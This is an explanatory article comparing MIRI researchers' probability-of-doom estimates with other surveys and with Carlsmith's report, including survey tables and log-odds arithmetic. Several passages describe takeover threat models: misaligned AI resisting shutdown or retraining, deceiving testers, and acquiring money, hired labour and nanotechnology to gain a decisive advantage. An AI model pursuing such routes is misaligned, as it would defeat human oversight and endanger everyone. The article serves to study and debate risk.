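# Probabilities of AI catastrophe given by MIRI researchers, and how they compare with other estimates

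## What MIRI is and what a probability of doom measures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, will probably kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Some have also given a number for this risk in surveys, interviews or written comments. People who follow the debate call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The known figures range from about 50 percent to 99.5 percent, the figure given by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. But they are estimates for several different questions, which may explain part of the spread.

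The term "p(doom)" began as insiders' slang but had reached the US Senate by 2023. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, recalls that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI that year by asking everyone present for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes.

### From building AI to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, the original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive since 2023, says this plan assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption when he looked into how to make an AI's aims match human ones. By about 2003 the institute had turned to this problem, which researchers now call alignment.

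Between 2006 and 2012 MIRI mostly built a community. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the forum LessWrong, where people still argue over p(doom) at length. The institute took its present name in 2013 and turned to the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 its leaders started a second line of research, with more engineering, because they had become more worried that powerful AI might come soon. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed".

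MIRI turned to advocacy in 2023, after its leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and the public reaction to ChatGPT had persuaded them that governments might listen. Bourgon's update ranks policy and communications above research and gives the policy goal as an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. A footnote records the dissenting view that research remains MIRI's comparative advantage and should stay a substantial focus. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the end of that year, according to MIRI (2025), the institute had a communications team of about seven and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement, and it still supported "a small amount" of alignment research. In 2026 MIRI added a daily news commentary, which its *Announcing* (2026)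 introduced as an experiment.

Three people at MIRI matter most for the numbers. Yudkowsky became chair of the board in 2023, when he was also a senior research fellow. Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI. He was executive director until 2023 and has been president since. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he is the primary author of most of the institute's mathematical research agenda. Rob Bensinger works in communications, and in 2021 he asked researchers at MIRI and elsewhere two questions about the risk from AI.

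All three expect current methods to normally produce misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers or deployers did not intend. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the reasoning. Engineers do not write a modern AI's aims into it. They run an algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet inspect the result and tell what it is aiming at. Many different aims could produce good behaviour in training, so the system will probably acquire a stand-in for the intended one, much as natural selection favoured reproduction and produced humans with a taste for sugar. To finish long and difficult tasks, an AI has to pursue its goals persistently and get around obstacles. Those obstacles include people who might switch it off or retrain it, and control over resources helps with almost any goal. MIRI also argues that tests on systems too weak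 to take over cannot establish how a system strong enough to take over would behave, so developers get only one real attempt.

### What a p(doom) leaves unstated

Two estimates are comparable only if they are for the same event by the same date, depend on the same assumptions, and account for other people's opinions in the same way. The question "what is your p(doom)?" doesn't specify any of these.

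"Doom" can mean that AI kills every human, that AI systems take control from humans, who might live on without any say in their future, or that an existential catastrophe occurs, which includes both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe, and may give it a much lower one. A reply to the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two hypothetical people who both expect AI to disempower humanity but not to kill everyone. One takes "doom" to mean disempowerment and gives 90 percent, while the other takes it to mean killing everyone and gives 5 percent. Their estimates differ because they define "doom" differently, even though they expect the same outcome.

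The "doom" in a probability of doom can include more than human extinction. In one of his 2021 questions, Bensinger asked for the chance that the future turns out far less valuable than it might have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his questions. Someone who expects humanity to survive in comfort but permanently lose most of its prospects should count that future toward the probability. Some people also include nuclear war or engineered pandemics in their p(doom).

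Probabilities of doom also depend on the period they cover. The probability that something happens by a given year can only grow as the year moves later, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists usages from "within 5-10 years" to "within 80-200 years", noting that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that a podcast host asked Soares, MIRI's president, whether he saw a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares put it at more than 50 percent. In his book, he is close to certain of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence. He has not softened his view, because the book's claim has no date, and he can be nearly sure of it while being much less sure that the catastrophe will happen within the decade.

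The book's claim is thus a conditional estimate, the probability of catastrophe if something else happens first. An unconditional estimate takes everything into account, including the chance that dangerous AI comes late or never. *The Problem* also gives a conditional figure, saying that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Quoting the number without that condition turns it into an unconditional forecast, which the document does not make.

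An invented example shows how the two kinds of estimate fit together. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that superintelligence exists by 2045, and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose also that the catastrophe would follow quickly, and that without superintelligence there is no catastrophe of this kind. Then:

probability of catastrophe by 2045 = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Someone who sees a 60 percent chance that superintelligence is built by a given date, and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, can truthfully give two different answers. The answer is 90 percent if an interviewer asks about the risk once superintelligence is built, and 54 percent if the interviewer asks about the risk from superintelligence built by that date. For a later date, by which the chance of superintelligence is 80 percent, the second answer would rise to 72 percent if the 90 percent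 stayed the same. However, decades of extra alignment research might lower the 90 percent.

A second person could also arrive at 54 percent with the inputs swapped, by thinking superintelligence by 2045 is 90 percent likely and catastrophe, given that, 60 percent likely. The first person has little faith in the technical work but some hope that nobody will build superintelligence. The second expects it to be built but has more faith in the technical work, so the two would probably spend a grant quite differently. Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom) and has complained that people with the same numbers may have wildly different models. He also wants any such probability to be conditional on what people do about the danger.

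MIRI's researchers also disagree among themselves about timing. Bourgon reports a poll from the autumn of 2023 in which most of them estimated how many years away artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, and one researcher answered 52. Because of this, researchers who agree completely about what superintelligence would do could still give very different probabilities of catastrophe in the next ten years.

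A probability that depends on a precise condition may describe a situation that never arises. The LessWrong post that reproduces Bensinger's questions recommends separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will use whatever techniques they have by then, so the first number may greatly overstate the danger, and listeners will take it for a forecast anyway. This objection is strong against anyone who quotes the conditional figure alone, but weaker against MIRI, which argues that the techniques will not improve enough in the time available, a further claim that needs its own defence.

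A person giving a probability of doom can honestly report either the result of their own reasoning, which forecasters call an inside view, or a figure shifted toward the views of others who have thought about the matter and may have noticed something they missed. The choice could matter a good deal for someone at MIRI, since their colleagues' views would mostly raise the figure and those of most outside researchers would lower it. The size of the shift depends on how much weight the outsiders get, and it is easier to calculate in odds than in percentages.

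### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At 95 percent, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds.

| Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 77 percent | about 3.3 to 1 | about 1.7 |
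| 95 percent | 19 to 1 | about 4.2 |
| 99.5 percent | 199 to 1 | about 7.6 |

Percentages understate differences near 0 and 100. Moving from 50 to 77 percent is a change of 27 points, or 1.7 bits of log odds. Moving from 95 to 99.5 percent is a change of only 4.5 points but 3.4 bits, twice as many, and it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in 20 to one in 200. Bits also measure the strength of evidence. An observation that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should add one bit to anyone's estimate, wherever they started. Moving from 95 to 99.5 percent therefore requires evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of about ten.

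A legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence has no reason to care whether the risk is 95 percent or 99.5 percent. The difference may matter a lot to someone who believes the higher figure and is choosing what to work on, because a project that doubles a 0.5 percent chance of survival adds only half a percentage point but raises the log-odds of survival by about one bit. Yudkowsky has said that his 2022 post "Death with Dignity" was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

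Odds also help in interpreting rough guesses. One critic in the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that such estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, so any p(doom) is compatible with anything from 0 to 100 percent. Another commenter answered that the factor should apply on a geometric scale. If the factor is applied to the odds, an estimate of 10 percent could mean anything from about 1 percent to a little over 50, which is a wide range but still rules out a good deal. The same tenfold error around 99.5 percent gives a range from roughly 95 to 99.95 percent, so the odds behind a very high estimate can be far off and catastrophe would still be very likely. The odds would have to be off by a factor of 199 to bring 99.5 percent down to 50 percent.

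A researcher can give very different probabilities of doom without changing her own view of AI, depending on how much weight she gives other people's opinions. Suppose her own reasoning yields 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, while the outsiders she respects say 10 percent, or 1 to 9. In bits, these are about +3.2 and −3.2. One common way to combine them is to average the log-odds. With equal weights, she gets 0 bits, or 50 percent. If she gives her own estimate three times as much weight as theirs, she gets about 1.6 bits, or 75 percent.

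### Who counts as a MIRI researcher

Here, "MIRI researcher" means anyone MIRI employed when they gave their figure, whatever their job title. People who had already left are former MIRI researchers. The definition is broad because one based on job titles would exclude the people whose figures others quote most. On MIRI's *Team* page in May 2026, only eight of 26 leaders and staff had "research" or "researcher" in their titles, and Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger were not among them. Because the broad definition groups a communications specialist with a mathematician, each figure should appear with the speaker's name and role at the time. *The Problem* gives its figure of "upward of 90%" on behalf of MIRI's research leadership as a group, which does not show what any one of them would have answered alone.

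## Surveys in which MIRI researchers answered

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who work on the long-term risks of AI, asking for two probabilities, and 44 replied. The five who said they worked at MIRI gave, on average, an 80 percent chance that misaligned AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The 22 who named another employer averaged 28 percent. A survey from the year before, with only one identified MIRI respondent, produced lower figures overall, and the organisers of the two surveys could not fully explain why.

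### The two questions

Both questions in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) ask "How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future ..." because of a given cause. The cause in question 1 is "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in question 2 it is "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

Both questions ask for unconditional estimates, since neither sets a deadline or assumes that anyone builds advanced AI. Question 2 roughly asks for the probability of an existential catastrophe from misalignment. It excludes futures that people ruin using AI systems that do exactly what they are told.

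Question 1 is harder because, according to a note, respondents had to compare our future with that of a world just like ours except for a huge effort on technical safety. Bensinger gave the example of ten thousand top researchers, running as software emulations of human brains, who work together for 200 subjective years well before artificial general intelligence arrives. Someone very worried about AI could still give a low answer if they thought that alignment was impossible or that companies would ignore the solution, since more research would then not prevent a bad outcome. One respondent gave a higher answer to question 1 (10 percent) than to question 2 (5 percent), reasoning that so large an effort might also fix failures of coordination that lead to disasters such as nuclear war.

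The survey gave no figure for "drastically", and readers on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, disagreed about what it meant. Bensinger would count the loss of 10 percent of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe. Another commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. Bensinger replied that the threshold hardly matters to anyone who expects a failure with general AI to destroy at least 98 percent of the future's value, but that he would probably include a figure if he ran the survey again. The threshold matters more for people who expect a mediocre future. One respondent who gave 20 percent to both questions had tried to compromise between "far better than the present, but could have been drastically better still" and the destruction of the world.

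A different reader thought a few answers were so high that he wondered whether some people had read the questions as asking how likely disaster is *if* safety research falls short. Another reader replied that he knew at least one person who would give a number that high to the question as written.

### Who answered

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and two academic centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The survey was open from 3 to 26 May. No respondents gave DeepMind as an affiliation, and 17 gave no affiliation.

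Bensinger published every response with the names removed and the order shuffled, so anyone can recompute the averages. The averages exclude one person who gave ranges, 10 to 50 percent and 10 to 90 percent, instead of single numbers.

| Respondents | Number | Question 1, mean and median | Question 2, mean and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 30 and 20 percent | 40 and 30 percent |
| MIRI | 5 | 70 and 80 percent | 80 and 70 percent |
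| OpenAI | 6 | 13 and 12.5 percent | 21 and 26 percent |
| All stated affiliations except MIRI | 22 | 19 and 12.5 percent | 28 and 26 percent |
| No affiliation stated | 17 | 33 and 20 percent | 45 and 35 percent |

Bensinger reported a median answer of 10 percent to question 1 among people with an affiliation other than MIRI. The two middle answers are 10 and 15 percent, so the median would usually be given as their average, 12.5 percent.

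On question 2, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66 percent, and the highest from anyone who named another employer was 63 percent. But of the five people who answered above 80 percent, only two gave MIRI as their affiliation, and the other three left the field blank.

Before he published the results, Bensinger invited forecasts of them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021). One forum user guessed that people at MIRI would average 40 percent on question 1 and everyone else 7 percent. The actual means were 70 and about 19 percent. In log-odds, his guesses were too low by about 1.8 bits for MIRI and 1.6 bits for the rest, so he judged the gap between the groups well but underestimated how worried both were. He had also guessed that MIRI people would average about 50 percent for existential risk from AI as a whole, but all five MIRI respondents gave higher probabilities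 for misalignment alone.

### The five MIRI answers

Even without the individual responses, the MIRI mean and median for question 2 reveal a split. Five answers that average 80 percent add up to 400. With a median of 70, at least three of them are 70 or lower, so those three add up to 210 at most. The other two must then add up to at least 190, an average of 95 percent or more. The published responses confirm this:

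| Question 1 | Question 2 | Log-odds of the answer to question 2, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | 98 percent | 5.6 |
| 98 percent | 96 percent | 4.6 |
| 80 percent | 70 percent | 1.2 |
| 50 percent | 70 percent | 1.2 |
| 26 percent | 66 percent | 1.0 |

The five MIRI researchers' answers to question 2 had a mean of 80 percent, but none of them was near that figure. Three put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment at about two-thirds, and two put it at 96 percent or higher. Only those two fit the common description of MIRI researchers as giving figures above 90 percent. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives more weight to the two highest answers and produces a figure of about 87 percent, which isn't close to any of the five answers either.

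The responses don't include names and give no basis for matching a number to a particular member of staff. All five respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, and one said they had also done a lot of work on governance or strategy.

Four of the five respondents left comments, which show how much an answer can depend on how the respondent reads the question. The person who answered 98 and 96 percent thought there was a large chance that the people deploying AI would not care what it did. This respondent still counted the outcome as unintended, because even careless deployers would at the back of their minds have expected something other than "instant death". If the respondent had not counted it that way, the answer to question 2 would have been about 85 percent instead of 96, which lowers the odds from 24 to 1 to less than 6 to 1.

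The respondent who answered 26 and 66 percent gave three reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but the company that builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, so that competition leads to disaster anyway. Or alignment might be impossible. In each case, more technical research would not prevent the bad outcome. The 26 percent is therefore a judgment about the value of research, and it is a mistake to quote it instead of the 66 percent as a MIRI researcher's p(doom).

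The respondent who answered 50 and 70 percent had imagined alignment research that was "much better" than today's, rather than the ideal effort described in the note. A larger effort would presumably prevent more bad outcomes, so this person's first answer might have been higher if they had read the question as intended. The respondent who answered 80 and 70 percent asked whether "wanted/intended" meant the deployers' current values or the values they would hold after reflection. An AI that faithfully carries out a foolish wish succeeds under the first reading but may fail under the second.

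Respondents elsewhere were no surer of their numbers. A respondent at CHAI or UC Berkeley who answered 68 and 63 percent added that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily shift those answers by tens of percentage points. A ten-point difference between two people in this survey therefore probably means little. The gap between 28 and 80 percent is harder to explain by mood, although one of those figures comes from only five people.

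### The twelve who did not identify themselves

Seventeen of the 117 recipients worked at MIRI, and twelve of them either did not reply or replied without giving an affiliation. If all twelve put the probability in question 2 at 28 percent, the average for people at the other organisations, the mean for the 17 would be 43 percent. If they all put it at 97 percent, as the two most pessimistic respondents did, the mean would be 92 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data alone cannot rule out any mean between them.

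Some of the twelve may be among the 17 people who left their affiliation blank. That group's mean answer to question 2 was 45 percent, compared with 28 percent among people who named an employer other than MIRI, and five of the 17 answered 70 percent or more. MIRI staff may have left the field blank because they could be identified in so small a team. Pessimists at other organisations would have had the same reason to do so if their colleagues gave much lower figures.

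Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. He checked one possible source of this bias, that MIRI staff had answered more readily because a colleague was asking. They made up about 15 percent of recipients and 19 percent of the respondents who gave an affiliation, or five people instead of a proportional four. This suggests that MIRI was not heavily overrepresented, but it does not show whether those five were typical of the 17 MIRI staff who received the survey.

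### An earlier survey with lower numbers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett 2021) was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 responses (56 percent). Its main aim was to learn which kinds of catastrophe they found most likely, but it also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The short version published in June 2021 left out this result, but one of the organisers gave it in a reply to Bensinger. The mean was 23 percent and the median 10 percent. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12 percent and the median 5 percent.

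Only one of the 43 people who stated an affiliation named MIRI, and the organisers did not publish that person's answer separately, so there is no MIRI figure from this survey. It is useful here as a check on Bensinger's survey, because it went to some of the same organisations only nine months earlier.

The check found a discrepancy between the two surveys. Clarke and his co-organisers defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Their definition includes deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes worse, and a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they lose most of their potential. Bensinger's question 2 covers only AI systems that fail to do what their deployers want. Clarke's broader question should have received higher answers, but its median was 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for Bensinger's.

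The answers to the scenario questions do show how far most of the field was from MIRI's view of the danger. Clarke and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a remainder. In one scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world. This is the scenario most associated with Yudkowsky and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three quarters of respondents gave it 20 percent or less, and 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate of it since entering the field. The organisers cautioned that people may have done so because other scenarios now seemed likely to happen first.

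The median respondent gave 50 percent in total to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over or gradually displaces human influence. The survey did not measure the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, and a person who puts that risk at one in a thousand could give the same answer. At least one person in a LessWrong argument cited the survey as if it had measured the overall risk.

### Explaining the difference

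The number of MIRI respondents, five in Bensinger's survey and one in the other, seems to explain only part of the difference between the results. Without the five, Bensinger's mean for question 2 falls from 40 to 35 percent, and the median stays at 30. If everyone who gave no affiliation is also excluded, in case some of them worked at MIRI, the mean is 28 percent and the median 26.

The two surveys also went to different organisations. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, which the earlier survey did not, while the earlier survey went to several smaller groups and policy centres. The earlier survey was meant for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past, so his survey may have reached more technical researchers who had spent little time on forecasting.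 Adding OpenAI and DeepMind cannot explain the higher numbers in his survey, because the OpenAI respondents were less worried than average and nobody identified themselves as working at DeepMind. FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy received both surveys. The 16 respondents to Bensinger's survey who were identified with these three organisations gave a mean answer of 30 percent and a median of 25 percent to question 2. If the choice of organisations explains the gap between the surveys, the people at the smaller groups must have been much more optimistic.

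Bensinger pointed to the way the earlier survey collected its answers. His own survey had an empty box for a number, while the earlier one had a list of 33 options from 0.0001 to 100 percent. Fourteen options were below 10 percent, the middle one was 20 percent, and only two, 95 and 100 percent, were above 90. People often take the spread of a scale as a hint about which answers are normal, and this spread suggested low ones. Someone who believed 98 percent also had to choose between 95 percent and complete certainty, while someone at the other end could distinguish one in a hundred thousand from one in a million.

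The responses are consistent with such an effect. Nine of 43 people gave 10 percent or less to question 2 when they could write any number, while at least half did when they chose from the list. But the same pattern would appear if the people who chose from the list were more optimistic, and only an experiment that randomly assigned the two formats within one group could separate these explanations. Bensinger doubted that putting the low options first mattered much, and seems to have put more weight on how many low options there were.

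He also conceded that his own role may have affected the answers. He worked at MIRI, and in the EA Forum exchange that led to the survey, he had just argued that others were underestimating the risk and that his 2017 prediction about safety researchers' views supported him. Respondents who had followed the exchange might have anchored on his view or given high probabilities to please him. The public could not see who gave each response, but Bensinger sometimes could, because he removed the names himself before publication. Any such influence was probably weakest on MIRI's own staff, who already knew their colleagues' views well.

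The organiser who replied to Bensinger thought the difference probably had several causes, including chance and the wording. To many people, a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more probable than an "existential catastrophe", though the two expressions are meant to be nearly equivalent. Some respondents to the earlier survey may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, although the survey defined it differently. Either effect would lower the earlier figures relative to Bensinger's. A two-question survey may also attract busier people than a long one, but it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the estimates.

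Before he ran the survey, Bensinger had suspected that pessimists hold back their numbers in public. He argued that someone who calls a risk improbable but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crank. Pessimists may also fear starting a panic, or being accused of it. If he is right, people should express more worry in anonymous surveys than in signed statements. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from August 2020, had produced lower figures than Bensinger's on roughly similar questions, so anonymity alone cannot explain his result. Anonymity also may not remove the pressure completely. One commenter recalled feeling uneasy in an anonymous 2020 survey about giving 65 percent to things for which he expected respected colleagues to give 10.

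The unexplained gap is more reason for caution about the overall medians than about the contrast between MIRI and non-MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger asked both groups the same questions, and both entered their answers in the same blank box. Even if the scale or wording raised or lowered everyone's numbers, MIRI's could still be far above the rest.

### AI Views Snapshots

Two and a half years later, Bensinger (2023) tried a different format in *AI Views Snapshots*. He complained that arguments about AI risk on Twitter had become tribal, and proposed that people publish concrete claims with probabilities instead. He made a chart of about a dozen statements on which people mark how likely they think each one is. They can also mark which other answers a reasonable and informed person might give.

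Most of the statements concern AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, labelled "STEM+ AI" on the chart. Users give the chance that it exists by 2035 and by 2100. They also give the chance that, if someone builds it, AI systems will be able to disempower humanity within ten years, and the chance that they will do so. Other rows are about whether humanity could in principle build vastly superhuman AI that reliably produces very good outcomes, whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time, and whether governments will generally be reasonable about the risk. Another is about whether it would be an unprecedented tragedy never to build STEM+ AI.

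The chart separates claims that a single p(doom) combines. One commenter put more than 99 percent on safe superhuman AI being possible in principle, and also more than 99 percent on researchers solving enough of the problem. Someone else could agree on the first and put the second near zero. The chart would show that these two people agree that a solution exists but disagree about the time and effort available.

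Bensinger linked to a copy with his answers. According to a reader who had seen it, he put the chance that technical research is less useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes at about 90 percent. The reader found this a little worrying from someone at an organisation focused on technical alignment research, but it is less surprising given that MIRI had turned to policy and communications that same year.

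Other commenters found ambiguities in the row that gives the chance that the first STEM+ AI disempowers humanity within three months. A low answer could come from confidence in alignment or from doubt that such a large change could happen so fast. Another commenter asked whether a well-aligned AI that took over and created a pleasant utopia would count as disempowering humanity. If so, a high answer would not necessarily mean that the person expects a catastrophe.

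Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, answered that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but would not exist by 2100. This seemed contradictory to another user, since anything that arrives by 2035 has also arrived by 2100. Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much in the meantime that the AI would no longer surpass them.

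## Nate Soares's figures in his comments on the Carlsmith report

Bensinger ran his 2021 survey after an argument on the EA Forum about a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had estimated about a 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed the report and put the chance at 77 percent or more. He split his figure into parts and gave reasons for each, so readers can see where he and Carlsmith disagree.

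### Six premises that multiply to about 5 percent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

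| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40 percent | 21 percent |
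| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The two answers of 40 percent lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects that a system with no tendency to seek power would be very hard to build. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and they can partly control those situations. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the system deceives its testers. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control.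 The world might still respond effectively at that point, though he thinks it would be in a dire position.

Carlsmith's figure is an unconditional estimate with a deadline. It covers AI systems that take power from humanity against its wishes, whether or not they kill everyone, but not people who misuse AI systems that obey them. He says the figure would be higher with a later deadline, or if he assumed that somebody builds sufficiently advanced AI. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

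Carlsmith has little confidence in the exact number. His central estimate varies between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind that day, and deliberately low and high values for the premises give results from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, an increase of at least one bit in log-odds. The note does not say which premises he had changed, but in his replies to Soares he had mentioned raising the probability of disempowerment, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from AI might already be most of the way to disempowerment. Raising that premise alone from 40 to about 78 percent would bring the estimate to 10 percent.

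### How Soares reached 77 percent

Carlsmith's appendix contains a shorter version of the argument that merges the six premises into three. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put his own numbers into it:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's answer divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 85 percent | 1.3 |
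| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35 percent | 95 percent | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20 percent | 95 percent | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5 percent | about 77 percent | about 17 |

Soares called these numbers "quick-and-dirty" and thought 77 percent was a bit too low. He suspected that his probabilities for the later premises were not extreme enough, and he thought catastrophe could come in ways the premises exclude. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that did not look attractive to deploy. "At least 77 percent by 2070" is therefore a more accurate statement of his estimate than "77 percent."

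He also said that most of the chance of survival came from having more time than he expects. Of the 23 percentage points left for survival, 15 come from worlds where nobody can build APS systems by 2070, about four from worlds where alignment turns out to be manageable, and another four from worlds where humanity withstands the misaligned systems that people deploy.

Those 15 points count as avoiding catastrophe only until 2070. Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came later, and Soares answered that the odds would be much better, but gave no figure. If he had thought later AGI just as dangerous, his estimate with no deadline would have been about 90 percent. Since he thought it safer, these inputs imply an estimate between 77 and 90 percent, before the upward corrections he wanted to make. The deadline matters when comparing his estimate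 with those of the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey, because their question had none.

### The disagreement with timelines removed

Soares expected powerful AI sooner than Carlsmith did, and it would be natural to suppose that this accounts for much of the distance between 5 and 77 percent. To check, assume that APS systems become possible by 2070 and multiply only the remaining premises:

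Soares: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

Carlsmith: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

Setting timelines aside widens the gap from about 72 percentage points to 82, or from about 5.9 bits to 6.7. Swapping the two men's answers on timelines would also leave a large gap. Carlsmith's total would rise from 5 to about 7 percent if he adopted Soares's 85 percent, and Soares's would fall from 77 to about 59 percent if he adopted Carlsmith's 65. The two differ most over what happens after somebody deploys a misaligned system. Soares thinks disaster is nearly certain then, while Carlsmith gives humanity a four in five chance of avoiding it.

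The comparison isn't exact, because Soares and Carlsmith had different systems in mind. Soares said he was using his own concept of a worrying system, one that can think long and deeply enough to reach technologies that could end civilisation. Such a system would probably be harder to build than the least capable APS system, and more dangerous. If so, his 85 percent is even further from Carlsmith's 65 percent than it looks, and some of his confidence about the later premises comes from picturing a more dangerous AI. Soares acknowledged that using his own concept might have moved part of the disagreement from one premise to another.

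### Soares's reasons and Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered the comments line by line. Soares then wrote some quick responses, a few of which Bensinger summarised for publication.

On timelines, Soares argued that researchers used to name specific things that AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go, but that AI had since done nearly all of them and nobody could clearly state the remaining obstacles. He said he would have no right to be indignant if AGI arrived in two years, though he did not claim to know that it was close. Carlsmith compared AI with the project of emulating a human brain on a computer, which may be less than half done despite more than 50 years of impressive progress in neuroscience. He also suspected that researchers understood too little about AGI to recognise any hurdles that remained. Still, he was sympathetic to much of Soares's argument, and both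 men were open to a bet.

Much of the rest depends on how much power an AI could get from better thinking alone. Soares thinks high-quality thinking is the main thing anyone lacks for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a capability great enough to defeat everyone else. In his view, a clever enough system with an internet connection could earn money anonymously, hire people to do physical work, and design technologies that humans have not managed to, such as nanomachines. He also expects the payoff from better thinking to come in jumps. A nanomachine design that is 90 percent correct doesn't achieve 90 percent of what a working one would. Similarly, he says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

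Carlsmith accepted some of this in his replies. He found the example of the six-year-olds fairly convincing, since making a model ten times larger might open up a similar gap in quality. He was less persuaded by the point about incomplete designs. He agreed that there is a sharp line between a machine that flies and one that doesn't, but the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time to get from there to crossing an ocean. He also said that without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking, it is harder to tell stories in which one AI defeats the world. Soares considered the case for such an advantage more or less settled.

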